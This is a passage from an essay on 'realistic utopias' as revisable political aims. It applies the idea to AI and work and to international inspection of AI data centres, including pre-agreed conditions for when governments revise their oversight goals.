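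The philosopher Patrik Baard's cautiously utopian goals are open to revision from the start. He and Edvardsson Björnberg developed the idea for environmental goals that take decades to reach, during which both knowledge and values can change. But a goal also has to be stable, because companies and other states won't plan around one that a government can change whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Revising an ideal also raises the question of who should decide what it is. Gillis gives the example of two attractive futures for work. In one, AI does the dull jobs and people keep the fulfilling ones. In the other, AI does all the work and people enjoy their leisure. A government that prefers the first should encourage AI that works alongside people, while one that prefers the second might prepare a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Experts can estimate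 the effects of each policy, but they have no special authority on how other people want to live.

A realistic utopia may therefore work better as a plan that citizens draw up together and keep revising than as a theorist's finished plan. A government could ask a group of citizens chosen by lot to consider the two futures of work, and ask a new group ten years later. In the meantime, it could adopt policies that help in either case, such as tracking which tasks AI takes over and supporting people who lose their jobs. Gillis adds that such a vision can be useful even if it proves impossible. If people find a future in which AI does all the work appealing, but AI can't do it all, they have still learned that they value leisure and could look for ways to share it more equally.

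The sociologist Erik Olin Wright looked for parts of an ideal that people have already built. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he asks whether an alternative institution is desirable, viable and achievable. An institution is viable if it would work as intended once set up, and achievable if people could get there from the present. His examples include Wikipedia and the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents helped decide how to spend part of the city's budget. Such cases provide evidence of viability that a blueprint can't, and they give people something to join.

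Two friendly governments could build a real utopia of AI oversight by each opening one data centre to the other's inspectors. They would find out whether inspectors can check a training run without learning how to copy the model. Success would be good evidence that oversight is viable but weak evidence that it is achievable, because friendly governments have little reason to cheat each other and rivals might not accept the same arrangement.

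All these approaches need a rule for deciding when to revise the aim. For international oversight, governments could agree in advance that missing a date changes only the plan, while a failure of one of the basic conditions changes the aim itself:

- If the inspectors catch only 70 of the 100 staged violations by 2029, governments improve the methods and set a new date.
- If they still can't reach 90 after two more trials, governments stop trying to verify limits on training and aim for something easier to check, such as sales of advanced chips.
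- If developers learn to build dangerous systems without large data centres, the register no longer finds the right places, and oversight has to focus on how people use AI.
- If inspections work but states race anyway, governments turn to penalties and the sharing of benefits.

Governments should write these conditions down before they know the results, and ask people who aren't bound by the rules to judge whether the conditions hold. Otherwise, whenever results fall short, supporters of oversight will be tempted to call the shortfall a delay, and companies that dislike inspections to call it a failure.
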